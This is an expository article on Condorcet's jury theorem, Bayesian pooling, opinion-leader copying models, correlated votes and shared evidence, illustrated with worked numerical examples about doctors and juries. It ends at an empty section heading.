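# Majority judgement when people learn from one another: jury theorems, herding and Bayesian pooling

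## Three ways to combine judgements

When a group faces a question with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime, it often adopts the answer that most members favour. Jury theorems are mathematical results on how likely that majority is to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first in 1785, for people who judge separately and then vote. In most real groups, however, members talk, watch one another and change their minds before they vote. Economists study this as social learning. Their formal models of it with many participants date mostly from the early 1990s, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) recount in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, although sociologists had models of social influence well before that.

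A group can combine what its members know in three ways. In independent aggregation, it counts judgements that members formed without seeing one another's. In Bayesian pooling, it collects all the evidence behind those judgements and uses the rules of probability to work out which answer the evidence favours. In the third way, members learn from one another before they vote. The first two are the natural standards of comparison for the third, because independent aggregation has the simplest theory and nobody can do better with a given body of evidence than an ideal Bayesian who holds all of it.

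### A panel and a patient

Suppose three doctors must decide whether a patient has a certain infection. Each doctor tests a separate sample. A test gives the right result with probability 0.7, whether the patient is infected or healthy, and before any testing the patient is equally likely to be either.

The *state* is the fact that makes one of the two answers correct, which here is whether the patient is infected. A doctor's *private signal* is the evidence the doctor has before learning what the others think, here one test result. *Competence* is the probability that one person's judgement is correct. A doctor with no other evidence does best to follow the test, so each doctor's competence is 0.7. *Majority reliability* is the probability that more than half of the group is correct.

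All of this assumes that there is a fact to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) requires only that the fact does not depend on how many people decide, how they deliberate or how they vote. Whether someone has an infection clearly meets that requirement. Elections are more contentious. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Condorcet took the correct decision in an election to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, so he had to assume that voters give an honest opinion about the general welfare rather than just express their own preferences. Critics of jury theorems often doubt that political questions have correct answers of this kind.

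The three test results are related because all three samples come from the same patient. If one doctor's test is positive, infection becomes more likely, and the chance that a colleague's test is also positive rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The theory therefore requires *conditional independence* given the state, which means that among infected patients, whether one test is right has no bearing on whether another is, and the same holds among healthy patients.

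### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. The result was neglected for a long time before Duncan Black revived it in the twentieth century. Kazmann derived it independently, and Grofman gave it its present name (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025, *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*).

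For three doctors the arithmetic fits on one line. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, the factor 3 being there because any one of them may be the doctor who errs. The sum is 0.784. For a group of any odd size *n*, one adds up the probabilities of every possible correct majority:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

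At competence 0.7, the formula gives the majority a 0.784 probability of being correct with three people, 0.837 with five, 0.874 with seven and 0.974 with 21. With 101 people, the probability exceeds 0.9999.

The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. The share of the group that is right is such an average, and its expected value is *p*. With *p* = 0.7, the majority errs only if the share falls below 0.5. The share typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.26 in a group of three, 0.10 in a group of 21 and 0.05 in a group of 101, so a chance drop of more than 0.2 soon becomes very unlikely as the group grows.

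This covers only the limit. That reliability rises at every step on the way takes a separate argument, and the easiest version adds people two at a time. Two newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing vote is as close as it can be. Take the step from three doctors to five:

- With probability 0.189 the first three doctors produce a wrong majority of two to one. Both newcomers are right with probability 0.49 and then overturn it, for a gain of 0.093.
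- With probability 0.441 the first three produce a correct majority of two to one. Both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.09 and then spoil it, for a loss of 0.040.

The net gain is 0.053, which raises the group's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.837. Rescues are more likely than spoilings whenever *p* is above one half. At exactly one half they are equally likely, so extra people add nothing. Below one half spoilings are more likely, and every enlargement makes the majority less accurate.

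The theorem's practical value depends heavily on how far competence exceeds one half. At *p* = 0.51, the majority in a group of 1,001 people is right only about 74 percent of the time. The gains also shrink as the group grows, even under perfect independence. At *p* = 0.7, going from one doctor to three raises the probability of a correct majority by 0.084, while going from five to seven raises it by 0.037.

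Modern versions of the theorem usually let competence differ between the two states, because one answer may be easier to recognise than the other. Suppose the test catches 80 percent of infections but clears only 60 percent of healthy patients. Average competence is still 0.7, and the theorem still applies because each doctor is right more than half the time in both states. A majority of three doctors is correct with probability 0.896 for infected patients and 0.648 for healthy ones, an average of 0.772. This is slightly below the 0.784 for equal competence in both states, because all three doctors face the easier case or the harder case together.

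The theorem's claim that large groups are nearly certain to be right has drawn more doubt than the rest of it. In *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann call this claim incorrect in almost all real applications, since people who never speak to each other can still share misleading evidence. They accept the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

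### Pooling by Bayes' rule

Now suppose that one person could see all the test results and draw the right conclusion from them. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form of odds. The odds of infection are the probability that the patient is infected divided by the probability that the patient is not, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 and a probability of 0.75 to odds of 3. The rule is:

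odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if infected ÷ probability of the evidence if healthy)

A positive result has probability 0.7 if the patient is infected and 0.3 if not. It therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A negative result multiplies them by 3/7. In general an independent signal of accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*), and because the signals are conditionally independent, the factors simply multiply. One positive and one negative result cancel exactly. With *h* positive and *k* negative results,

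$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

Condorcet had a version of this formula for when both answers are equally likely beforehand. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived the version for any prior odds.

If the odds start at 1, they end above 1 when most results are positive and below 1 when most are negative. The ideal Bayesian therefore always gives the same answer as a majority vote. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey for mathematicians, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) reach the same conclusion from a classical lemma of statistics, which implies that no other way of estimating the state from equally informative yes-or-no signals is right more often than following the majority.

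Our three doctors therefore cannot do better on average than the 0.784 reliability of a simple vote, however long they talk or however cleverly they reason, unless the discussion produces new evidence or corrects someone's misreading of a test.

Voting and pooling can disagree when the starting odds are uneven or the judges differ in competence. Suppose that only one patient in ten has the infection, so the odds start at 1/9. Two positive results and one negative bring them to 7/27, a probability of about 0.21. Most of the tests are positive, but the patient is probably healthy, and only three positive results would make infection more likely than not. Unequal competence can also cause disagreement, because better judges then deserve more weight.

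Unlike a bare count, pooling also shows how confident one should be in a particular verdict. List distinguishes the "global" question of how often majorities are right from the "local" question of how likely this one is to be right, given how the votes fell. When the three doctors vote two to one, two opposing votes cancel and one remains, so confidence is 0.7, the same as with a single doctor. After a unanimous vote it is 0.927. Split votes occur 63 percent of the time and unanimous ones 37 percent, so the weighted average confidence is again 0.784. The global and local probabilities can also differ widely in larger groups. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers with competence 0.7 and a fair coin to break ties. Before the vote, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right. After an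 eight to six split, it has a 0.845 chance.

Because the formula depends only on the margin, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, with a margin of 14 rather than 12. This is correct within the model, though List's readers may find it hard to accept. But 1,000 people with competence 0.7 would almost never divide so evenly, and a sensible observer of such a vote would begin to doubt that their competence is 0.7. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, estimate competence from the vote itself, which makes the size of the jury matter as well as the margin.

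### What people can learn from one another

Members of a group usually learn from one another and adjust their own judgements, rather than handing all their evidence to one ideal reasoner. Social learning here means changing one's judgement because of what others do, say or believe. Bikhchandani and colleagues' definition also covers watching how other people's choices turn out. Social learning belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the deliberation phase, when people form and revise their judgements. In the aggregation phase, a voting rule turns the final judgements into a verdict.

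How much a person can learn from a colleague depends on whether they can see the colleague's choice, stated belief or evidence. Suppose two of the doctors, Ines and Jonas, have positive test results and show them to the third, Karim, whose own test is negative. Karim now believes the patient is infected with probability 0.7, so he votes "infected". A fourth doctor, Lena, then joins them.

If Lena sees only Karim's choice, she learns nothing about his test, because he would have voted "infected" with a positive result too. Had he judged alone, she could have inferred his result from his vote with certainty. She therefore needs to know what he had seen before voting to judge how much she can infer from his vote.

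Lena learns more if Karim states his belief than if she sees only his choice. With a positive test of his own he would have said 0.927, so anyone who knows what Ines and Jonas showed him can infer from a stated 0.7 that his test was negative. *Bayesian Learning without Recall* (2016) points out another practical advantage: a stated belief already takes account of how good the person's signal was, whereas someone who observes a choice has to supply that weight. But a stated belief doesn't show which evidence produced it. A belief of 0.7 may rest on one positive test, or on two positive and one negative. Suppose that Lena's own test is negative and that she too has seen Ines's positive result, so her odds are 1. If she treats Karim's 0.7 as fresh evidence, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 and also reaches 0.7, but she has counted Ines's test twice. Two of the four tests are positive and two are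 negative, so the correct probability is 0.5.

To count each test result once without reconstructing anyone's reasoning, she needs to see all the test results themselves, with the names of the doctors who ran them.

These cases are not always clearly distinct. Mossel and Tamuz give the example of a trader whose bid may reveal exactly what the trader thinks an asset is worth, or only whether the trader thinks it is underpriced or overpriced. They report that models can have widely different outcomes even when they differ only in how much an action reveals. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another. They eventually settle on the correct choice if they see all earlier signals, but often settle on the wrong one if they see only earlier choices.

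People also differ in what they do with the information. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) sort the research on communication before a vote by what people communicate and by whether they process it with Bayesian or strategic reasoning or with a rule of thumb, such as adopting the opinion of a person they happen to meet. Lena's double counting is a processing error, whereas Karim chose as he should have, even though his vote was uninformative.

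### The typical member and the majority

Social learning can change both the probability that a randomly chosen member is correct and the probability that the majority is correct, but the two need not change together. Braha and de Aguiar calculate both for voters who repeatedly imitate or oppose one another.

Three doctors with one test each are enough to show how far the two can come apart.

| What the doctors do before the vote | A typical doctor is right | The majority is right |
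|---|---|---|
| Each follows only the doctor's own test | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| All share their results, and each applies Bayes' rule | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Two ignore their own tests and copy the third doctor | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Sharing the test results improves each doctor's accuracy by more than eight percentage points but leaves the panel's verdict exactly as reliable as before, because the majority vote already used all three results. Sharing still helps a patient who will see only one of the doctors. Copying makes no doctor less accurate, but the panel loses everything it had gained from having three members, because two of the test results no longer affect the vote. Measuring only individual accuracy would therefore miss both that sharing does not help the panel and that copying harms it. In some settings, members become more accurate individually while their majority becomes less accurate.

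## Votes that depend on one another

When two of the three doctors copied the third, the panel became no better than a single doctor. People rarely copy so completely. They follow someone they trust on some questions and their own judgement on others. A majority can withstand some copying, but how much depends on the size of the group and the pattern of dependence.

### Followers of one leader

The standard model comes from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989). In it, a group has one opinion leader, such as a senior doctor, a newspaper or an advertising campaign. The leader is right with probability *p*. Each follower copies the leader with probability *c* and otherwise votes on a private signal, which is also right with probability *p*. *13 theorems in search of truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) had already included a theorem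 about this kind of leader.

Copying leaves each follower's competence unchanged, since *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p* = *p*. But it makes the followers' errors cluster on the questions that the leader gets wrong:

- If the leader is right, a follower is right with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.
- If the leader is wrong, a follower is right only by ignoring the leader and having a correct signal, which has probability (1 − *c*)*p*.

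With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.76 and 0.56. In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes settles at one or the other. Both are above one half, so the crowd is almost surely right even when the leader is wrong. If *c* rises to 0.3, they become 0.79 and 0.49, and a mistaken leader now takes the crowd along. The crowd can overrule a mistaken leader as long as (1 − *c*)*p* is greater than one half, which means

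$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

At *p* = 0.7 the threshold is about 0.286. Above it, a very large crowd makes all of the leader's mistakes and no others, so its reliability is exactly 0.7. In the limit there is nothing in between, except at the threshold itself. Smaller groups change more gradually:

| Probability of copying | 3 followers | 21 followers | 101 followers | Limit for very large crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
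| 0 | 0.784 | 0.974 | above 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.910 | 0.966 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.838 | 0.826 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.7 |

A copying rate of 0.3 barely reduces the accuracy of three followers, but it removes nearly all the accuracy that a crowd of thousands gains from its size. Above the threshold, enlarging the group eventually makes it less accurate, because a large group does not overrule a mistaken leader by chance, as a small one sometimes does. At a copying rate of 0.5, the best size is five followers, whose majority is right with probability 0.752.

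The leader's competence does not affect the threshold, because the threshold depends on how followers vote when the leader errs. If the leader's competence were 0.9, a large crowd above the threshold would be right with probability 0.9, and one below it would still be almost surely right.

The model also extends to more than two options. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, restates a theorem in which the critical copying rate is *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the average margin by which private signals favour the right answer over any rival. With two options and competence 0.7, the margin is 0.4, which gives 0.286 again. The theorem's guarantee can be weak for groups of moderate size. Karge's example has 100 voters, five options, a margin of 0.3, a copying rate of 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time. The guaranteed probability of a correct result is only 0.48, although the true probability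 may be higher.

### How much correlation is too much

Copying rates are hard to observe, but anyone with a record of past votes and correct answers can estimate how strongly people's errors are correlated. Karge converts copying rates into correlations. If the leader and followers are equally competent, the correlation between two followers' votes is *c*², the probability that both copy the leader. The threshold of 0.286 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.082.

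So weak a correlation can matter because a larger group does not average it away. If every member has competence *p* and every pair has correlation *r*, the share of correct votes in a group of *n* has the variance

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\right]$$

The 1/*n* term disappears as the group grows, which is why independent majorities approach certainty, but the *r* term remains. At competence 0.7 and correlation 0.082, the share of correct votes typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.13, even in the largest crowd. Depending on the pattern of dependence, the share may still fall below one half on some questions.

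In 1992 Krishna Ladha used the average correlation to give a condition under which a majority is still more reliable than a typical member. When all members have the same competence, the condition comes to

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r < \left(1 - \frac{1}{2p}\right)^2$$

At competence 0.7, Ladha's condition allows an average correlation of up to 0.036 among 21 people, 0.072 among 101 and 0.082 in the limit. The limit is the square of the leader model's threshold because the condition has to hold for every pattern of dependence with the given average, and the worst pattern is a leader with just enough influence to determine the majority's vote. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For groups of 12 or fewer, it guarantees nothing even when votes are independent, although a majority vote among three independent people already beats one person.

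Dependence can also build up from voter to voter without a leader. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, modelled this with a Pólya urn, a standard model of contagion. Suppose an urn holds seven white balls, for correct votes, and three black ones, for wrong votes. The first voter draws a ball, votes accordingly and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The next voter is right with probability 8/11 after a correct vote and 7/11 after a wrong one. Every voter still has competence 0.7 when nothing is known about the other votes, but any two votes have a correlation of 1/11, or about 0.091. Early errors can permanently raise the share of black balls. Pivato (2017), surveying this work in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, notes that the majority in such a model remains better than an individual but does not approach certainty.

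### Why negative correlation helps

If each voter instead keeps the ball, a correct vote removes a white ball and makes the next correct vote less likely, so the correlation between votes is −1/9. Three voters who draw from this urn have a correct majority with probability 0.817, compared with 0.784 if they put each ball back and 0.764 if they add a ball as in Berg's model. Seven voters always have a correct majority, because the urn has only three black balls and so at least four votes must be correct.

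The voters in this example make as many errors on average as before, but they spread them more evenly across questions, so wrong answers seldom outnumber correct ones on any question. In the variance formula, a negative *r* offsets the 1/*n*. A variance cannot be negative, so the average correlation in a group cannot be lower than −1/(*n* − 1). At that limit the offset is complete and the share of correct votes never varies. For 101 people the limit is only −0.01, so a large group needs very little negative correlation to become much more reliable.

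Pivato suggests that societies might make voters less likely to err together by bringing together people who think differently and by exposing voters to opposing opinions. Ladha made a similar argument for a free press. Pivato also mentions adversarial trials and rival political parties, but warns that members of the same party tend to err together, which may outweigh the benefit of rivalry between parties.

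### The same correlation, different majorities

So far a single number, the pairwise correlation, has represented the whole pattern of dependence between votes. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski's 2010 work with showing that this is not enough, because groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlation can have very different majorities.

In the leader model, a correlation of 1/11 at competence 0.7 corresponds to a copying rate of about 0.302. This is just above the threshold, so a very large crowd is right with probability 0.70.

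Votes can also be correlated when nobody copies anybody, because some questions are harder than others. In one model, everyone has the same competence on a given question and votes independently, but competence varies between questions according to a Beta(7,3) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with mean 0.7. The pairwise correlation is again 1/11, because people tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. A very large crowd errs only on questions where competence is below one half. These questions have probability 46/512, or 0.09, so the crowd is right with probability 0.91. Berg's urn has the same long-run behaviour, since its proportion of white balls eventually settles at a value with this same distribution.

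Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2012), in *Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury*, used linear programming to find the best and worst cases. For three doctors with competence 0.7 and correlation 1/11, the majority's reliability can lie anywhere between 0.673 and 0.891. In the worst case, errors tend to come in twos, which is just enough to defeat the majority, and never in threes. In the best case, any errors come either singly, which leaves the majority correct, or in threes, where the third error does no further harm.

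If three doctors are each right with probability 0.7 and the correlation between every two of their votes is zero, the probability that the majority is right can still be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.91. Condorcet's figure of 0.784 requires the three votes to be independent as a group, which is a stronger condition than independence between every two of them.

For a very large crowd with correlation 1/11, majority reliability ranges from 0.68 to 1. The crowd is practically infallible if competence is 0.84 on half of the questions and 0.56 on the other half, because both figures are above one half. It does worst if a little under half of the crowd is right on 32 percent of the questions and about 80 percent is right on the rest. The leader model is close to this worst case. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that for groups of any size,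 pairwise correlation has no effect on majority reliability under some patterns of dependence.

*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) gets a definite answer by assuming that votes have no dependence beyond their pairwise correlations. Under this assumption, positive correlation always makes a majority of competent members less reliable. For three doctors with competence 0.7, majority reliability is 0.784 − 0.252*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the panel is less reliable than a single doctor once the correlation exceeds one third. But the assumption is only consistent for small correlations. Among 101 people with competence 0.7, the correlation can be at most 0.02, which makes the approach better suited to committees than to electorates.

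Under the same assumption, if a correct decision requires *k* correct votes out of *n*, the effect of correlation is proportional to (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) − *p*, where *p* is the members' competence. Correlation therefore has no effect when (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) equals *p*. With 11 people of competence 0.7, this happens when eight votes are required. Positive correlation does harm if fewer votes are required but helps if a larger supermajority is required, because people who are right together reach a high quota more often.

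Such a correlation-robust quota can be used without knowing the correlation, but it can make a correct decision less likely than a simple majority would. Eleven people reach eight correct votes with probability 0.570. A simple majority of them is right with probability 0.922 if their votes are independent, and with probability 0.695 at the highest correlation the model allows.

### Juries that learn and grow alike

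Competence and correlation may also change together over time. In Kaniovski and Zaigraev's 2026 model, jurors gain experience but also drift towards consensus, and consensus discourages them from thinking for themselves. With competence *p* and correlation *r*,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha p\,(p_{\max} - p) - \beta p r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma p\left(\frac{1}{n-1} - r\right) - \delta r$$

Competence grows towards a ceiling, *p*max, at a rate set by α, while correlation lowers it at a rate set by β. Correlation starts at zero and grows faster when jurors are more competent, on the assumption that able people take agreement among able colleagues as a sign that they are right. New information gradually reduces the correlation at a rate set by δ. The benchmark for the jury's majority is one person who learns alone and so reaches the ceiling.

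When all four rates equal 1, juries of three or five end up less reliable than the lone learner, whatever the ceiling. Juries of seven or more can end up more reliable, unless the ceiling is close to 0.5 or 1. With a ceiling of 0.8, the equations give a majority reliability of 0.63 for three jurors, 0.78 for five and 0.86 for seven. The small juries do worse because their members become more correlated and also learn less. Individual competence stops at 0.61 in the jury of three and at 0.73 in the jury of seven.

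The number seven comes from setting all the rates to 1, not from estimating them from data, so it is not advice on jury size. When consensus does ten times as much damage to learning, individual competence in a jury of three with the same ceiling falls to 0.15. Part of the advantage of larger juries is also built into the model, which limits correlation to 1/(*n* − 1). For any set of rates and any ceiling below 1, a large enough jury provably overtakes the lone learner, but this result also relies on correlation falling as the jury grows.

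### When correlation thins out

Whether correlation fades in larger groups depends on where it comes from. If people are correlated only with a few friends or relatives, most pairs in a large population are uncorrelated, so the average correlation over all pairs becomes tiny. Suppose 1,000 people live in households of ten, and each household votes as one, independently of the others. The correlation is 1 within a household, but the average over all pairs is 0.009.

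Pivato proved that large groups find the truth in cases like this. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem has two main conditions. Each voter's competence must exceed one half by at least some fixed amount, and the average covariance between voters must shrink to zero as the group grows. (The covariance of two votes is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, which is *rp*(1 − *p*) for equally competent voters.) The probability of a correct majority then approaches 1. The variance formula shows why: as the group grows and the average covariance shrinks to zero, so does the variance of the share of correct votes, and the share settles at its expected value, which is above one half.

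Ladha had already proved a very similar result for majority votes. Pivato's version also covers questions with many possible answers and any voting rule whose outcome depends only on the average of the votes, including plurality voting and taking the mean or median of numerical estimates. It applies to social networks in which people's votes are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even when a few people have enormous numbers of contacts.

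A single leader with a fixed influence on everybody violates the covariance condition, because the correlation between each pair of votes stays at *c*² however large the crowd becomes. Yet the crowd is still almost surely right below the threshold, so vanishing covariance is sufficient for success but not necessary. The theorem also gives no group size at which reliability becomes high, which makes it little help in judging whether a committee of 15 is reliable.

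### Can followers remain independent?

Philosophers who wanted to apply Condorcet's theorem to democracy disagreed about whether ordinary political influence makes the theorem inapplicable. John Rawls thought that discussion clearly makes votes dependent. Jeremy Waldron replied, in effect, that independence fails only if one voter chooses an option just because another did. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that votes may or may not be independent when voters share an opinion leader.

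The theorem requires that one voter's being right tells us nothing about whether another is right, and this is compatible with perfect agreement. Two voters who always follow an infallible leader always agree, but each was certain to be right anyway. If the leader has competence 0.7 and both follow without exception, however, their correlation is 1. For partial deference to a fallible leader, Estlund constructed this example:

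| | Both voters right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Estlund gives an example with two voters and a leader whose competence is 0.8. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 and agrees with the leader with probability 0.6. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6², as independence requires. Estlund compares them with voters of competence 0.55 who ignore the leader, and concludes that deference can make people more competent without making them dependent on one another.

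Estlund's general rule is that deference does not in itself violate independence if voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. (This is for rates of one half or more.) Voters who choose at random when to agree with a fallible leader fail this test, so they need some ability to tell when the leader is wrong. A little algebra makes the rule more concrete. If the leader has competence *x* and a voter is right with probability *b* when the leader errs, then

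competence − rate of agreement = (1 − *x*)(2*b* − 1)

The rule is therefore satisfied exactly when voters are right at least half the time on the questions the leader gets wrong. In the model of Boland and colleagues, *b* is (1 − *c*)*p*, and the rule gives the same threshold of 0.286.

But this is the threshold at which a crowd can overrule its leader, and the voters in such a crowd need not be independent. At a copying rate of 0.2, followers are right 70 percent of the time and agree with the leader 66 percent of the time. They satisfy the rule, yet the correlation between their votes is 0.04. Estlund allows that voters who satisfy the rule may still be dependent, but he attributes this to some further cause, such as one voter following the other, whereas here the leader is the only cause.

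The independence in the table also depends on an odd balance. When the leader errs, the two voters are always both right or both wrong, and a negative correlation when the leader is right offsets this. Estlund saw that such a balance would be strange in real life and gave a second example, with the same competences, in which the voters were meant to be independent in each situation and overall. They are independent when the leader is right. But when the leader errs, both are right with probability 0.2375, and independence would require 0.25. No choice of numbers can make the voters independent both in each situation and overall if they are right more often when the leader is right, because their chances of being right then rise and fall together.

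Such balancing is impossible in larger groups. Estlund's voters are right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent of the time otherwise, so the expected share of correct votes depends on whether the leader is right. This dependence alone gives the share a variance of 0.0025. If no two voters were correlated, the variance would be 0.24/*n*, which is less than 0.0025 when *n* is above 96, so some voters in any group larger than that must be correlated. Estlund imagined 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, and thought that at least 9,980 of them might still count as independent. With about 500 people in a faction, this could be true only if followers were hardly more likely to be right when their leader was right than when the leader was wrong.

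Large groups can nevertheless benefit from the discriminating kind of deference that Estlund had in mind. Suppose followers are right 85 percent of the time when a leader of competence 0.8 is right, and 55 percent of the time when the leader is wrong. Their competence is 0.79 and the correlation between their votes is 0.087, so they are not independent. If they have no other connection, a very large crowd of them is still almost surely right, because more than half can be expected to vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. The 55 percent is a demanding assumption, since a good leader may err precisely when the available evidence is misleading, and the followers often have the same evidence.

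## Shared evidence and the limit it sets

People who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. If the banks' balance sheets look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They will also err together if they rely on the same faulty theory, or even if bad weather gives them all a headache.

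The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems sorts these common causes into shared evidence, shared perspectives (such as a common method or set of concepts) and shared conditions (such as noise or heat) that affect judgement but are irrelevant to the answer. Having people vote secretly or in separate rooms does not remove any of these causes.

### Holding common causes fixed

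The philosopher Hans Reichenbach connected correlation with common causes in a book published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out his principle. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause, and they are independent given that cause. An earlier version of the entry gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but almost always at the same time, which suggests a common source. It adds that the principle does not seem to hold universally, and that philosophers disagree about when it does.

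Conditioning on a common cause means considering only the cases in which it takes one particular form. Suppose a group faces two kinds of question. Each person is right with probability 0.8 on the five questions in six where the shared evidence is helpful, and with probability 0.2 on the rest, where it is misleading. Average competence is 0.7, as it was for the doctors. Within each kind of question, people judge independently.

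Two people are both right with probability 0.64 on a helpful question and 0.04 on a misleading one. The average across questions is 0.54, whereas it would be 0.49 if their answers were independent. If an observer who doesn't know which kind of question the group faces learns that one person was wrong, the chance that the other is right falls from 0.70 to 0.53, because the mistake makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading. If the observer already knows that the evidence is misleading, the chance stays at 0.2.

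Condorcet's theory usually holds only the state fixed, which is not enough to make votes independent when jurors share evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is highly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to err too. With the numbers above, the eleventh juror's chance of being right would be almost exactly 0.2.

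Holding the state fixed can even create dependence. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, two experts predict whether two parties will form a coalition, which needs support in both. One expert studies only the first party and the other only the second. Someone who knows the coalition will fail, but hears the first expert predict success, can infer that the first party is probably willing and the second probably is not, so the second expert will probably predict failure.

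### One body of evidence

Jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, and the law usually forbids them to use anything else. A larger jury therefore adds interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence. In Dietrich and List's model, the state (here, whether the defendant is guilty) affects the votes only through the evidence, and jurors vote independently given that evidence. They may still disagree, for example if one juror takes the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another takes it as a sign of guilt.

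The model distinguishes a correct vote, which matches the state, from an ideal vote, which is the one a person who does not know the truth would cast after interpreting the evidence as well as possible. The two differ when the evidence is misleading, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to cast the ideal vote, whatever the evidence. The probability may be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

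Let *q* be the probability that the ideal vote is correct, and *s* the probability that a juror casts it, taking both to be the same in every case. Let *M*(*s*) be the majority reliability that Condorcet's formula gives for competence *s*. A majority is correct if the evidence is sound and most jurors read it well, or if the evidence is misleading and most jurors misread it:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = q\,M(s) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1 - M(s)\bigr)$$

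As the jury grows, *M*(*s*) approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *q*. A very large jury almost certainly reaches the ideal verdict, but this verdict is correct only as often as the evidence is sound.

The example of the six questions fits this formula with *q* = 5/6 and *s* = 0.8, which gives 1/6 + (2/3)*M*(0.8).

| Group size | Independent evidence, competence 0.7 | Shared evidence, average competence 0.7 |
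|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.795 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.811 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.833 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.833 |

Sharing evidence lowers the probability of a correct majority by only 0.02 in a group of three, but by 0.14 in a group of 21, where adding more members barely helps. Larger groups do worse on the misleading questions, because people get these right only by misreading the evidence. One person does so 20 percent of the time, a majority of three 10 percent, and a majority of 21 0.1 percent.

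Members of a crowd can overrule a mistaken opinion leader if they copy rarely enough, because they also have private signals. Jurors have only the shared evidence and nothing to correct it with, so any chance that it is misleading lowers the limit on the majority's accuracy by the same amount.

Shared evidence also limits how confident a verdict can make anyone. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. With independent evidence and competence 0.7, the probability of guilt after a unanimous "guilty" vote is 0.927 for three jurors and more than 0.9999 for twelve. With the shared evidence of the example, the probabilities are 0.823 and 0.833. Dietrich and List point out that if a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95, even a unanimous jury of ten million may not be enough.

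This difficulty depends on what a "guilty" vote means. It can arise if jurors vote "guilty" whenever they think guilt more likely than not. Dietrich and List also consider an ideal juror who votes "guilty" only when the evidence meets the court's threshold. If the members of a very large jury try to apply that standard, a "guilty" majority almost always means the evidence is sufficient, so the court can convict. But more guilty defendants go free, because evidence that makes guilt 90 percent probable now calls for an acquittal.

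It is optimistic to assume that most jurors will read any evidence well. Economists who share a faulty theory, for example, would misread the same figures in the same way, so consulting more of them would not bring the majority closer to the ideal reading.

### Which facts to hold fixed

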